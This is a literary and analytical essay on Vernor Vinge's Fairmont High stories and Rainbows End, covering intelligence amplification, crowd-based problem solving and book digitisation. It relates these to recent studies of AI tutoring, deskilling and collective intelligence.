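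Miriam plans to find the hidden set of a summer film. Studios launch their films by scattering clues in the real world, and whoever finds a set first can win a part in writing the script. Miriam has noticed that rangers closed the Torrey Pines park several times in the spring without a convincing reason. During one closure they let in some visitors from Cold Spring Harbor, most of whom were in town for a symposium at UCSD. The organisers had called the symposium at less than eighteen hours' notice, so Miriam read the proceedings, which she thought were feeble. She then found that a film studio, Foxwarner, had helped to pay for the symposium, and that two famous biotechnologists who attended had deals with the studio. She also rented the views of tourists on the heights nearby and spotted odd animal movements in the park.

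Miriam is better than other people at noticing which dull records belong together, and she needed no secret information to do this. Juan can add one fact, because his mother is guiding Foxwarner's people around the desert east of the city. He could probably guess how she encrypted the details, but he tells Miriam they are sealed. He expects Miriam to argue, as Bertie would have, but she tells him it is good to be respectful.

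The park has no network of its own, so they take old Marine equipment that Miriam finds in the basement. The goggles are heavy and show a coarse picture. They cannot pin an image to a wall, and the menu stays in the corner of Juan's view wherever he looks. But they can see heat, and all their optics and processing are built in. A hand-held probe has a radar attachment for finding tunnels. The batteries are the bottom halves of military ration packs, and most are nearly flat. When the car drops them off in the evening fog, Juan is shivering. Software that would have reminded him to bring a jacket is cheap, but he had persuaded his mother that it made stupid mistakes. William, Miriam's grandfather, has brought spare coats.

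They find a network of mouse tunnels and mice that are much too clever. Bertie interferes despite Miriam's precautions, and the book weblog Speculiction notes with some disbelief, in *Review of Fast Times at Fairmont High by Vernor Vinge* (2014), that he uses dung pellets. According to the story guide Writing Atlas, Vinge leaves the ending open but implies that Miriam and Juan will get an A.

Speculiction's reviewer enjoyed the classroom scenes but thought the mice spoiled a good story about school. But the mice give the children a problem that Miriam's kind of skill cannot fully solve. She was right that something was going on in the park, but she still thinks the mice belong to the film, while William suspects a secret laboratory. The global network might not settle the question either, because the hardest part of using it is often telling truth from fantasy. Earlier in the story, Vinge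 explains that the made-up material surrounding a film often grows more elaborate and more consistent than serious databases, and stays online for years.

### Search and Analysis

In the 2004 story, Mike Villas takes Search and Analysis at Fairmont. His teacher, Louise Chumlig, tells the class that searching may look simple but that they also have to understand the results. "In the end, you've got to know something about something," she says. Somebody, probably a pupil attending only as an image, asks whether she means all the courses they got C's in. She does, and she tells them not to let those skills die and recommends "a special form of preanalysis that I call 'study.'"

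That day's lesson is on turning the results from an answer board into better questions. Mike listens for a while and works out for himself that someone who posts on a genetics board without knowing what a ribosome is will get no help from even the best interface. Anyone can look up in a second that a ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins. But a beginner would have to look up half the words in the answer, then half the words in the definitions, and would still not know which of two plausible answers to doubt. He then stops listening and goes back to spying on his classmates for the lizard.

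Dr. Xu agrees with Ms. Chumlig, but says that some people are simply better at this than others and that she is not as sharp as she was. She asks what happens if they try as hard as they can and it still isn't good enough. Ms. Chumlig hesitates, then answers that this is a problem for everyone. Her theory of life, which comes from games, is that "There is always an angle." She says each of them should find out what makes them different and build on it. Then they will have something to offer other people, who will offer something back. This is the "synthetic serendipity" of the title, luck that people have to make for themselves. Her answer is kind but incomplete, because being different is valuable only if somebody wants what you have.

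The twins Fred and Jerry Radner find an easier way through school by submitting a shop project that FedEx delivers from Vancouver just before class. They get an A. Their teacher, Mr. Williams, doesn't ask where the project came from or how it works, and Fred admits that explaining it would have been a problem.

### Building the flapping wings

Dr. Xu gets her answer that afternoon, when she and Mike have their own shop class with Mr. Williams. She has no project, and she has arranged the parts list on her laptop to look like a printed catalogue. Mike's view of the list moves as he looks around, so he links her screen to it. The version she gets is poor and lurching, but she spots some little wings and says they don't look very stable. Mike had noticed that too, but not from anything visible on her screen, and he wonders how she knew.

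An aircraft with passive stability rights itself after a gust because of its shape, as a paper dart does. An aircraft without it needs sensors and constant corrections. Mike says that hardly anything in the catalogue is passively stable, and he offers to work on stability if she finds a power supply. He spreads a few dozen of the tissue wings on the table and runs simulations with a package from a supplier called ReynoldsNumbers-R-Us. The name refers to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to compare a moving fluid's momentum with its stickiness. The number is low for something as small as an insect, so air behaves more like syrup and experience with full-sized aircraft is a bad guide.

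Xu goes back and forth between her laptop and the wings, which she pokes with her fingers. With almost no outside help, she works out how to power them. Within a few more minutes they have five possible designs, and Mike shows her how to program the machine that makes the parts so they can test a couple of dozen variations at once. They throw handfuls into the air, and all of them fall to the floor in seconds.

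Marie Dorsey's team, at the other end of the table, has been making machines that Mike took for crawlers. Marie says they are fliers, and that hers won't be brain damaged. Xu looks at them and says they probably don't have enough power for their weight. Marie blushes, silently consults her friends, and asks to use Xu's solution, with official credit. Her machines are making small hops by the time the bell rings. Xu and Mike keep going, merging the improvements from each batch into the next, and after three more generations all their machines fly.

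Each is amazed at the other. Mike admires her for designing the power system without any online computation. She points out that he worked out the stability in less than an hour, when she would have needed days just to set up the simulations. "It's easy with the right tools," he says. He tells her he is nearly failing "bonehead math", and promises that she could do such analysis too if she learned to search and use the right packages.

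He is probably too modest, since he had to choose a suitable package, set up the problem and recognise a good result. But he could not have written the package and might not notice if it were wrong. Xu can tell at a glance why somebody else's machine won't fly. The scene is the best evidence in the stories for Ms. Chumlig's advice, because he and Xu can each do something the other cannot. It also depends on a lucky match, since with a partner like one of the Radners, Xu might have had nobody to learn from, and her next attempt at a technical paper would have gone no better.

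Mike later learns that three pupils who won IBM fellowships at a rival school had all been in Ms. Chumlig's classes. It occurs to him that teachers may be people who help others "on a time scale of years".

### Blue pills and just-in-time training

Juan Orozco does not want to wait years, so he takes one tiny blue pill a week from a supply hidden in his bedroom. An illicit laboratory makes the pills to order, without filler or packaging, and on principle he tries not to look at them. They improve his memory and help him learn skills faster, but do little for pure mathematics. He expects to find the vocational exam easy because of them.

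The pills also have a side effect. Sometimes Juan's mind goes so blank that he cannot remember his own name. These episodes are something like epileptic fits and have always passed within moments, but nobody can be sure what a custom street drug will do next. The school forbids drugs, and when Mr. Alcalde mentions this at the assembly, Juan thinks the principal is looking at him. He takes the risk because of his father. He never finds out what he could do without the pills, and Bertie, who supplies them, has an interest in keeping it that way. A month before the exams, Bertie had Juan search the literature on how electrons move during organic decay. Juan thought this was a silly puzzle that let him test himself under low stress, but Bertie can now use the results in his own unlimited project, on biodegradable network nodes.

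In *Rainbows End*, the military has the same ambition. Just-in-time training, or JITT, can make people experts in a subject within days or weeks. Carlos Rivera, the librarian, learned Mandarin this way in the army. The training worked so well that he still slips into Mandarin and then struggles to get back to English, which the book's characters call being stuck.

Alice Gu, Robert's daughter-in-law, has been through JITT many times, taking on a new specialty for each assignment with the Marines. This makes her one of the country's most valuable analysts. But she comes home from training distant and confused, and her daughter, Miri, is frightened of what it is doing to her. Alice is doing what Juan dreams of in the earlier story, learning the best of everything in days and replacing it when something new comes along.

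On the night of the library riot, Alice is on duty as the senior analyst when she breaks down, trapped in her own training. Her opponents have caused the breakdown deliberately, with Robert's unwitting help, because her history of JITT makes her easy to disable. Her colleagues lose her judgment when they need it most, and they also have to deal with the disruption her collapse causes. JITT can do more harm than the slow education that left Luis Orozco with a useless skill, because it can leave the learner unable to use any skill at all.

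Vinge does not give enough detail to show whether such training could work, but the idea has an uncomfortable logic. If skills go out of date in two years, a person who takes three years to learn one will always lose money. Employers will want training that takes days, and the people who tolerate it best will get the most of it.

### Robert Gu's recovery

In the stories, doctors can cure one terrible disease completely and do nothing about the next. Characters in the novel call this a "heavenly minefield", and Mike Villas calls it a crapshoot. His great-grandmother has an incurable form of dementia, while a classmate forty years older than his mother looks about his mother's age.

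In "Fast Times," William Gu is a recovering patient whose treatment has left his skin young and smooth, with a film of sweat on it. He twitches because his nervous system is still reconnecting to the rest of his body. Juan looks up the symptoms in the car and finds Alzheimer's Recovery Syndrome, which about fifty thousand people have at the time of the story. Most will end up healthy, but with personalities that have changed unpredictably.

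Robert Gu, William's counterpart in *Rainbows End*, is lucky in nearly every aspect of his treatment. In his mid-seventies, he regains his mind, his strength and the looks of a teenager. He remembers his poems and remembers being a great poet, but the new lines he writes are lifeless, and he still has enough taste to know it. At first he reacts much as he always has, by hurting people. He harshly criticizes work that Juan presents in class, but Juan later agrees to teach him to use wearable computers in exchange for lessons in using words.

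Robert also begins to enjoy taking things apart to see how they work, which never interested him before his illness. His doctors can tell him that such changes happen, but not why he got this one. For the school's end-of-term demonstrations, he and Juan arrange for groups of young musicians in distant places to perform music from Beethoven's Ninth Symphony together. Juan writes the words, while Robert, the famous poet, has to find a way to keep the players synchronised despite the network's changing delays, and he is proud of his work.

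Vinge does not settle whether Robert exchanged one talent for another or had the new one all along. Robert had spent his whole life on poetry and despised most other work. Now he has lost what he was best at, must attend a school full of gadgets, and is surrounded by children who know more than he does. Any of these might make a proud man try something else. He also grows kinder, and that change has just as many possible explanations.

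Dr. Xu, who never had dementia, had lost her energy to age, and she stopped caring about her work after her girlfriend died. Treatment has given her back the energy she had at sixty and, she thinks, perhaps the same native intelligence, but she still doesn't know the engineering she missed over two decades. For both her and Robert, medicine restores the ability to learn, and the school has to teach them what they missed.

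### Finney's objection

Vinge's argument depends mostly on the first of his methods, skill with ordinary tools, because it is the only one open to everyone. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, doubted that this skill was enough. In *Vinge's Fast Times* (Finney, 2002), a review he posted to a mailing list, he found the technology fascinating, but his main complaint was that better connections and displays would not enable children to solve Putnam-level mathematics problems, or people to learn a programming language in hours.

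The details of Ms. Wilson's exam strengthen his objection. She forbids teamwork and outside research, so an honest pupil gets nothing from the network, and contact lenses can only improve how the page looks. Her pupils therefore depend on the software and on how well she has taught them to use it. The symbolic software of 2001 could already factor a polynomial or work out an integral much faster than a person. But a Putnam question usually asks for a proof, and most of the difficulty lies in finding the idea behind it, which no program then on sale could do.

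*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reported that a language model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam questions when given a great deal of computation for each one. Vinge was therefore right that a thirteen-year-old with good software would one day be able to hand in the answers. But this is a poor defence against Finney, because the child contributes so little. If the software could do everything, the exam would no longer test Juan. His score of six out of ten makes sense only if the software does part of the work and he has to do the rest.

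### What people can do after the help has gone

Researchers have now run experiments similar to Fairmont's exam week. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four ninety-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they sat an exam without books or computers. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their usual notes and textbooks, a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or a tutoring version of it. Teachers supplied the tutoring version with solutions and common mistakes, and the researchers instructed it to give hints without giving away the answer.

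During practice, the pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with only notes, and those with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the notes-only group. The tutor group did about as well as the pupils with only notes. Many of those using the plain chatbot had asked it for answers, though it was right only about half the time. They did not realise afterwards that they had learned less.

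A newer model would make fewer mistakes, which would raise the practice scores, but it would not discourage copying. The experiment also covered only a few hours of teaching, so it cannot show how pupils would do after years of practice with such tools, which Vinge's children have had.

Two other trials had better results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, with half of them starting with the tutor. The median gain on tests was more than twice as large with the tutor, and students usually took less time. Their instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor in advance and designed it to take students through one step at a time. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team and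 Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools, in which human tutors checked an AI's messages before pupils saw them. Pupils who got this help solved the first problem of the next topic 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils helped by human tutors alone.

All three trials compared people who were learning a subject, and the results are fairly consistent. A tutor that makes pupils do the next step can help them or at least do no harm, while a machine that hands over the solution leaves them worse off. This fits Ms. Chumlig's view of learning. However, the two successful trials tested pupils soon after the lessons, and people who sell teaching software ran one of them.

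*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin from the AI company Anthropic, is closer to Finney's second example. They gave 52 programmers who knew Python a set of tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without it. The group with the assistant scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The assistant did not make the group significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to it. Participants who asked it to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code.

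The AI group could produce working programs within the hour, but they hadn't really learned the library. This supports Finney's doubt about learning a language in hours. However, the test covered only a small library in a single session, and none of the participants had taken a course on how to learn with an assistant, as Fairmont's pupils would have.

The gains can be large when people keep their tools. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas as good as those of pairs without it. Patsy's father could reasonably cite this result to question the purpose of the naked exam.

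Alcalde could cite evidence from doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using an AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without the AI was 22.4 percent. This was not a randomised trial, and a change in the mix of patients or a heavier workload might account for some of the fall. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and the rate fell within a few months.

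Experts can also misjudge how much AI helps them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR began a second experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that AI was now probably saving programmers time. It could not say how much, partly because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI.

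## How strangers are combined to solve problems

*Agent-based models of collective intelligence* (2018) accepts Engelbart's case for a partnership between people and computers, but points out that adults can do little to raise their own general intelligence, which limits what each person can contribute. The usual way around this is to work in groups. Vinge's characters do so constantly, mostly with people they will never meet. On an answer board, people who share an interest solve a problem together without pay. In an affiliance, somebody pays for the work and passes it down a chain of subcontractors, each of whom deals only with those directly above and below them.

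### Answer boards

In "Synthetic Serendipity", Vinge describes the boards as "kindred minds batting problems around". Someone posts a question, people who like that kind of question reply, and the asker uses the replies to write a better question. The results are often good, though not for the complete beginner whom Mike Villas imagined. In the novel, Juan Orozco thinks of a less obvious case, someone on a genetics board who believes transcription is a kind of translation. Transcription copies a gene from DNA into RNA, and translation then uses the RNA to build a protein. A beginner who confuses the two can still write a reasonable-looking question and get a correct answer that is no use to him. Juan thinks such a person could spend months getting nowhere.

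When Vaz claims in chapter 1 of *Rainbows End* that he and his colleagues have only scientific interests, even Rabbit tells him that a board might be almost as good and fast, at a thousandth of the price. But Vaz wants temporary control of a laboratory. On a board, he would have to announce a crime in public and hope that enough readers would want to help. An affiliance lets him hire people without telling them what the job is.

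### The lizard's offer

Mike meets his recruiter inside a dinosaur game, for which he has designed a small species. The recruiter appears as one of these creatures, a giant lizard scaled up to four storeys. It shows him a dissected specimen and calls the colour scheme a cliché. When he says he can do other things, it replies that he will fail at those too if he never delivers, which Mike already fears. Then it occurs to him that nobody is paying the lizard to be nasty, so it must want something.

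The lizard offers Mike affiliate status on a project. Mike asks how far down the chain it is, and the lizard guesses very far, but says it can pay real money for each answer it passes upward. The sum it names would buy him a visit to the park every week for a year. He demands twice that. The lizard agrees at once, and he feels sure it is grinning, presumably because he could have asked for more. eBay backs the payment certificate, so he does not have to trust the lizard to pay.

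The search criteria for the older students Mike is to befriend cover retired politicians, military officers and bioscientists, and also the parents of people who now hold such jobs. Mike immediately points out that they might be setting people up for blackmail. The lizard answers that it wondered whether he would notice. It adds that he can quit if he gets in too deep, and Mike takes the job.

In class, Mike finds that some ordinary students are also on the list. One of the older ones, Doris Nguyen, is a former homemaker with no important connections in her past, but she stays on the list because her son is at Camp Pendleton, the Marine base. By now the list looks a lot like one a spy would want. Mike is following up his queries to the certificate authorities, hoping to learn who is above the lizard, when Ms. Chumlig silently threatens to make him repeat the course, and he stops.

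That evening the Radner twins pass on gossip that Ms. Chumlig has a second, unadvertised job at a rival school. Mike replays his recording of the morning and compares the lizard's English with hers. If she is behind the lizard, she both hired him and interrupted his search. She could not have told him much anyway, because the lizard's own employer had described only its broad interests.

The novel confirms his suspicion at the end of chapter 4, when Rabbit visits the lizard, whom Vinge now identifies as Chumlig, and complains that she has cut Juan off just as he was looking into Robert Gu's family. She wants Juan, her affiliate, to learn to approach people, but she doesn't want him hurt, so she tells Rabbit to keep away from him. Rabbit is working for the three intelligence officers, though it does not yet know what they are after, and Braun and Mitsuri do not know that Vaz is protecting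 his own project. So Juan runs the errand for money, while Chumlig treats it as a lesson, Rabbit as an amusement, Braun and Mitsuri as an investigation, and Vaz as a cover-up.

Vinge left the exchange about blackmail out of the novel. Juan hesitates because he is bad at talking to people, and the lizard calls him a chicken. The change makes Juan more innocent than Mike, just when the danger has become real. Robert Gu earns Juan the top bonus because Robert belongs to a particular Marine family, and Vaz later uses that connection to disable Alice.

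### Recruiting in turn

Mike is no better than Juan at talking to strangers. To work up the nerve to approach Ralston Blount, he covers the old man with the image of a buffoon and tells himself it is only another monster. Blount says that money isn't everything in his situation, so Mike suggests that anyone with certificates like these must be important and might offer favours instead. Mike is now vouching for whoever issued the job, though he has no idea who that is.

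Blount doesn't accept at first, but he agrees to talk to others on the list. Helping them with their school projects earns Mike a small credit under the affiliance. By the end of the day, Blount has signed on and is working with Doris Nguyen, and Dr. Xu has joined too, after her success with the flapping wings. Mike walks home whistling because he has coordinated something for the first time. The older students benefit from having met one another, regardless of what the people at the top wanted. In the novel, Blount's recruitment leads him into the laboratory tunnels with a backpack full of illegal equipment.

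A real competition has since shown how well such chains can work. In December 2009 DARPA, the American military's research agency, put up ten red balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. The winning team, from MIT, promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on up the chain. Each payment was half the one before, so the total for a balloon could never reach $4,000, however long the chain grew. The team found all ten in less than nine hours. Its members knew what they were looking for and why, unlike Mike.

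Even the person who thinks he is in charge can be mistaken. Tommie Parker, the engineer among the library plotters, was once ahead of all his students, but by the time he retired he struggled to teach courses that crossed several fields. In chapter 18 he is delighted to have found a "design coordinator", who takes his general idea and farms out the details to people all over the world. When he needs an optical fibre thin enough to lay unnoticed through the tunnels, he says that it will exist once he and his coordinator are done. He doesn't know that the coordinator is Rabbit, or that the devices he is about to plant in the laboratory are there for somebody else's inspection. When he remarks that it is odd to put them so deep in the equipment, his friends quickly change the subject.

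### The analysts

Governments in the novel keep large numbers of specialists on call and connect them for particular investigations. The prologue shows the basic method in the inquiry that uncovers the weapon test. The analysts quickly produce a thousand conjectures and imagine half a million ways to test them. Each conjecture becomes the root of a search tree, and over two days the analysts extend the branches that survive testing and prune the rest.

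If each test has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, half a million tests will produce about 25,000 false alarms. To expect fewer than one, the analysts would have to reject any result that chance would produce more than once in 500,000 tests. Vinge calls this caution only "statistical restraint", but it matters to the plot. Amateurs have already noticed the strange rise in nougat sales and sensibly dismissed it, because anyone who watches trillions of things will see some one-in-a-million events. The professionals get further because they can run experiments on selected groups of viewers.

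Chapter 20 shows a pool at work. Robert's son, Bob, is officer of the watch for the southwestern United States, responsible for the safety of about a hundred million people for four hours. He has some fifteen hundred dedicated analysts, who can draw on hundreds of thousands of services. He sees the analysts as a tangle of points joined by coloured threads, which change from second to second as they revise their assessments. His wife, Alice, runs the pool that night and has made the tangle unusually clear. Bob starts by asking the analysts who specialise in far-fetched threats what he should worry about.

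The analysts' list contains most of the answer. It includes a near-certain riot at the UCSD library, a possible Indo-European connection, the nearby biotechnology laboratories, a rise in illegal computer imports and more short-term visitors from South Asia. The analysts also consider whether these items are linked, but they rate the chance so low that it is off the scale.

As the riot grows, the analysts concentrate on it, even specialists in subjects as distant as forensic virology. Bob keeps trying to spread their attention, since the riot could be a diversion from something elsewhere. Alice doubles the pool of analysts and keeps redirecting them to the laboratories, whose security systems report no problems. She is looking in the right place, but Bob has good reason to think she is becoming obsessed. She recently trained for an audit of those same laboratories, and they look less suspicious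 the more she investigates, but he hesitates to overrule her.

The agencies also get in each other's way. Alice takes over the genomics division of the Centers for Disease Control, and Bob expects complaints about it afterwards. The FBI asks to take charge of the riot and sends a stream of legal references in support, but Bob refuses. Stewart Brand wrote in MIT Technology Review that these swarms of analysts "can also collapse into procedural dispute". The worst damage that night, though, comes from losing Alice. She breaks down and orders an attack on the campus, which Bob cancels with eight seconds to spare. Her deputy needs two minutes to restore order, and until then he has only "a mob of bright people watching a million data feeds".

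Vaz's own analysts, working from across the Pacific, are more successful at first. One finds ten seconds of old video showing two children looking at a crushed robot. Others ask who the children are and whether the robot belongs to Vaz, and he gets a warning before Miri and Juan reach his door. But the analysts also have lives and side jobs outside the pool, and Rabbit uses their affiliances to get into Vaz's private network.

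### What is superhuman here

Each of these groups does something that no member could do alone, but so does a company that builds airliners, and few people would call that company a superhuman mind. Vinge's groups are faster and much easier to assemble, and they can form around a question that nobody was asking the day before. It is less clear that they understand more than people do.

Unlike the schoolchildren in Algiers, who could explain what they had noticed about the epidemic so that others could check it, the people at the bottom of Juan's affiliance could not explain its purpose. Vaz, at the top, has an ordinary human mind and many people working for him. The affiliance gives him more power but doesn't necessarily make anyone wiser, because people who cannot see its goal cannot object to it. Mike did raise a good objection, but he could only act on it by resigning.

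In his talk for Accelerating Change, Vinge (2005) said that "humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and that technology could enlist it little by little. He was arguing that as many people as possible should benefit from intelligence amplification. Answer boards fit this hope well, but affiliances are harder to reconcile with it, because an affiliance can enlist just as many people while using almost none of their judgment.

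### Experiments on groups

Vinge's claim could refer to collective intelligence, which groups achieve by working together, or to the wisdom of crowds, which doesn't require people to talk to each other at all. Researchers try to keep the two separate, but *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, notes that people often confuse them. In an early example of the wisdom of crowds, the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox from a competition at a livestock fair in Plymouth in 1906. The middle guess was within 1 percent of the right answer, though many individual guesses were far off.

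Combining strangers' estimates works when people make different mistakes, so that the errors cancel. If they share even some of their errors, a bigger crowd soon stops helping. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors, if any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand people is only about as accurate as the average of ten who are fully independent. Alice doubled the pool, but this would have added little if everyone was reading the same false reports from the laboratories. Bob was right to want the analysts spread out, although this meant moving them away from the truth.

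In *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving* (2002), Steinbock, Kaplan and colleagues tested something closer to Vinge's idea while he was writing the novel. They had 57 students solve a puzzle with eight sliding tiles, and software combined many people's choices into a single solution. The groups did better than individuals on difficult puzzles but not on easy ones, and they took longer. Vinge's groups are nearly always faster than individuals, which is plausible when people can divide up a search but less so when each move depends on the last.

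The best-known finding comes from *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), published in *Science* by Anita Williams Woolley and her colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the rest, just as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The researchers called the underlying factor "c". It was only weakly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members, or with that of the most intelligent member. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading other people's feelings and took turns in conversation.

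If this is right, an affiliance is a poor way to make a group intelligent. Juan doesn't converse with the people above him, and nobody takes turns when orders go down and answers go up. The shop class, where Mike and Dr. Xu each kept noticing what the other had missed, is a much better example of an intelligent group.

Other psychologists have questioned what c measures. *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012), a literature review, reports Woodley and Bell's suggestion that c may mostly reflect personality, since agreeable and stable people work well together on almost anything. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged c more seriously in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' individual intelligence accounted for most of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking did not help. Woolley and others replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and more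 than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. This is a much larger body of evidence, though it comes partly from the people who proposed c. All this research concerns small groups, and a pool of fifteen hundred analysts may behave quite differently.

More recently, researchers have tried to let large groups hold a real conversation. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024) describes a system that divides a crowd into small discussion groups and passes ideas between them, so that well-supported ideas spread faster. Groups of about 35 people used it to take a standard test of visual reasoning. They got about 80 percent of the questions right, which the researchers equated to an IQ of 128, while people working alone got 46 percent. The lead author, Louis Rosenberg, runs the company that makes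 the system.

The result is impressive but not superhuman. The cleverest person in a random group of 35 should have an IQ of about 130, so the group did roughly as well as its best member might have done alone. That is still useful, because strangers seldom know which of them is best. The test also left out the main advantage of Vinge's groups, which is that their members have different information. Everyone in the test saw the same puzzles, and none required special knowledge. The amateurs who traced the epidemic each had records from a different city, and even the cleverest of them could not have drawn the map without the others.

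## The shredded library and the battle of belief circles

In *Rainbows End*, strangers can quickly combine whatever is online, including most things written since 2000. Older writing is harder to access. Zulfikar Sharif, the graduate student, complains in chapter 12 that he can spend days in the library stacks and learn almost nothing about an old poet. Max Huertas, who made his fortune in biotechnology, plans to use a tree shredder to make older writing easier to access.

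### How the Librareome works

Robert Gu comes across Huertas's Librareome Project when he goes to UCSD's Geisel Library to see real books. Whoever has hijacked Sharif's wearable steers him to an unguarded loading dock. On the fourth floor, he finds empty shelves and air thick with paper dust. Two workers in masks are pulling books off the racks and throwing them into a machine. He doesn't recognize its noise at first because he has only heard it outdoors.

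The machine rips up each book, binding included, and fans blow the pieces down a long fabric tunnel. Thousands of tiny cameras in the lining photograph every scrap from all sides as it tumbles past, and the scraps drop into a bin at the far end. Software then turns the pictures the right way up, matches the torn edges and puts the text back in order. Sharif explains that the machine tears the paper because hardly any two tears are alike, while a blade would leave millions of identical straight edges.

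Huertas adapted the software from his genetics business. In shotgun sequencing, biologists break many copies of a DNA molecule at random, read the fragments, and have a computer join them where they overlap. Celera used this method in its race with a public consortium to read the human genome. *Vernor Vinge's Rainbows End Predicts Shotgun Meme Sequencing* (2006), a review of the novel, likens Huertas's company to Celera.

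The comparison is inexact because a library usually has one copy of a book, so the torn pieces touch at their edges but never overlap. The software's task is closer to solving a jigsaw puzzle, and if a piece goes missing, nothing else in the building contains the lost words. Robert makes this objection by holding up half a page that the machine dropped. Sharif admits that there will be some losses, but says that other major libraries are joining the project so that the programs can check one copy against another. A second copy would tear in different places and supply the missing overlap, so Huertas can improve his results only by shredding more libraries.

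Sharif, who has just looked the figure up in the project's own publicity, says the errors could come to less than a few words per million volumes. If an average book has 80,000 words, that would be less than a few errors in 80 billion words.

### Why Huertas is in a hurry

Robert remembers that Google has already digitised the books. The librarian Carlos Rivera agrees, and says this was the protesters' first argument and may still be their best. But Huertas is offering a faster, more unified and very cheap alternative. He wants to combine nearly everything people knew up to about twenty years ago into one cross-referenced database, which would take up only a few petabytes (a few million gigabytes). His lawyers and software can also send tiny royalties to the copyright owners without asking for new permissions.

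Huertas is paying the State of California for six months in which he alone can sell what the database reveals. Carlos says people might ask it, for example, who was behind a series of art forgeries in London, or where the oil money was really going late in the last century. Even if nobody hid the answers, they may be scattered over hundreds of books that no single person has read together, much as Miriam Gu's evidence about the nature reserve was scattered over dull public records.

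Huertas is shredding the books to save time. A gentler method could produce the same database, but more slowly, and if he loses a few weeks, his customers may decide to wait until the monopoly ends, when they can get a more complete version for free. He also has a rival, Chinese Informagical, which has the rights to the British Museum and the British Library and is about to start work with better equipment.

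### The old scholars' protest

Winston Blount, the former dean, tells Sharif that he has misunderstood what the stacks are for. In thousands of visits, Blount seldom found what he went in for, but the books next to it answered questions he had never thought to ask. Ms. Chumlig teaches her pupils to make this kind of luck for themselves, and a search engine is poor at providing it because somebody has to type in a question first. But Blount is really defending the order of the books on the shelves, which a good database could preserve. Carlos objects more carefully that the shredding is evil, but not the digitising itself.

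The protesters' motives are mixed. Blount hopes the cause will revive his career, and Tommie Parker enjoys watching things break down. Robert is sincerely horrified by the shredders, but he soon has a private reason to stay involved, since Rabbit has promised him his poetry back. Blount is delighted to learn that the first books shredded were science fiction, because he blames the genre for ruining the teaching of literature. According to a rumour, the project started with science fiction because geeks would complain less.

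On the day of Robert's visit, a choir outside sings against the Librareome, and people around the world join in, badly out of time. The audience peaks at two million. Robert's intrusion halts the shredding, and the crowd celebrates. The university's administrators wait for the fuss to die down, then bring in extra shredders one night and finish two floors before the protesters notice. By chapter 15 only the sixth floor still has its books, and the plotters plan to break into the vaults where Huertas stores the scraps.

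### What the students get

Robert found the library nearly deserted during the lull after the protest, but in chapter 15 it is full of students. So far they have only a first version of the text for catalogue sections HB to HX, which run from economic theory to socialism. Even so, Carlos says people have consulted the library's older holdings more in the past week than in the previous four years. Many of the new users are faculty members, whom Blount calls hypocrites. Anyone can also reach the collection over the network, and Huertas allows some free access even during his monopoly.

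By Vinge's broad definition, this is intelligence amplification on a large scale. A student with a decent question can now search thousands of books at once, though it doesn't make anyone cleverer. On his way home, Robert thinks the San Diego Historical Society would benefit too. The society maintains an overlay that removes the housing estates from the hills and makes his car look like a 1960s Ford Falcon. With Huertas's database, its members could recreate the past much faster.

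However, the gains will not reach everyone at the same time. For six months, the most valuable answers will go to whoever can pay Huertas for them, and a company that learns where the oil money went has no reason to tell anyone.

### Belief circles

The administrators invited a belief circle to rebuild the library as the one in the Dangerous Knowledge stories, when they could have given the students an ordinary search page. The stories are comic fantasy in the manner of Terry Pratchett, written by Jerzy Hacek, a character Vinge invented. Hacek's fans supplied the imagery and installed physical props.

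Robert sees the result when Carlos takes him down the stairs. The walls look like old stone. He reaches out, expecting smooth concrete, but feels something slippery with patches of lichen. Behind a carved door, shelves rise out of sight under a violet light. The books hiss and whisper, and *Das Kapital* pulls at its chains. Students pile several books together to combine their contents, and the pages nuzzle one another. Every database operation has a physical counterpart like this, and Carlos says most users prefer it to standard reference software. The spines still carry their Library of Congress codes, so a student with Blount's habits could probably still browse.

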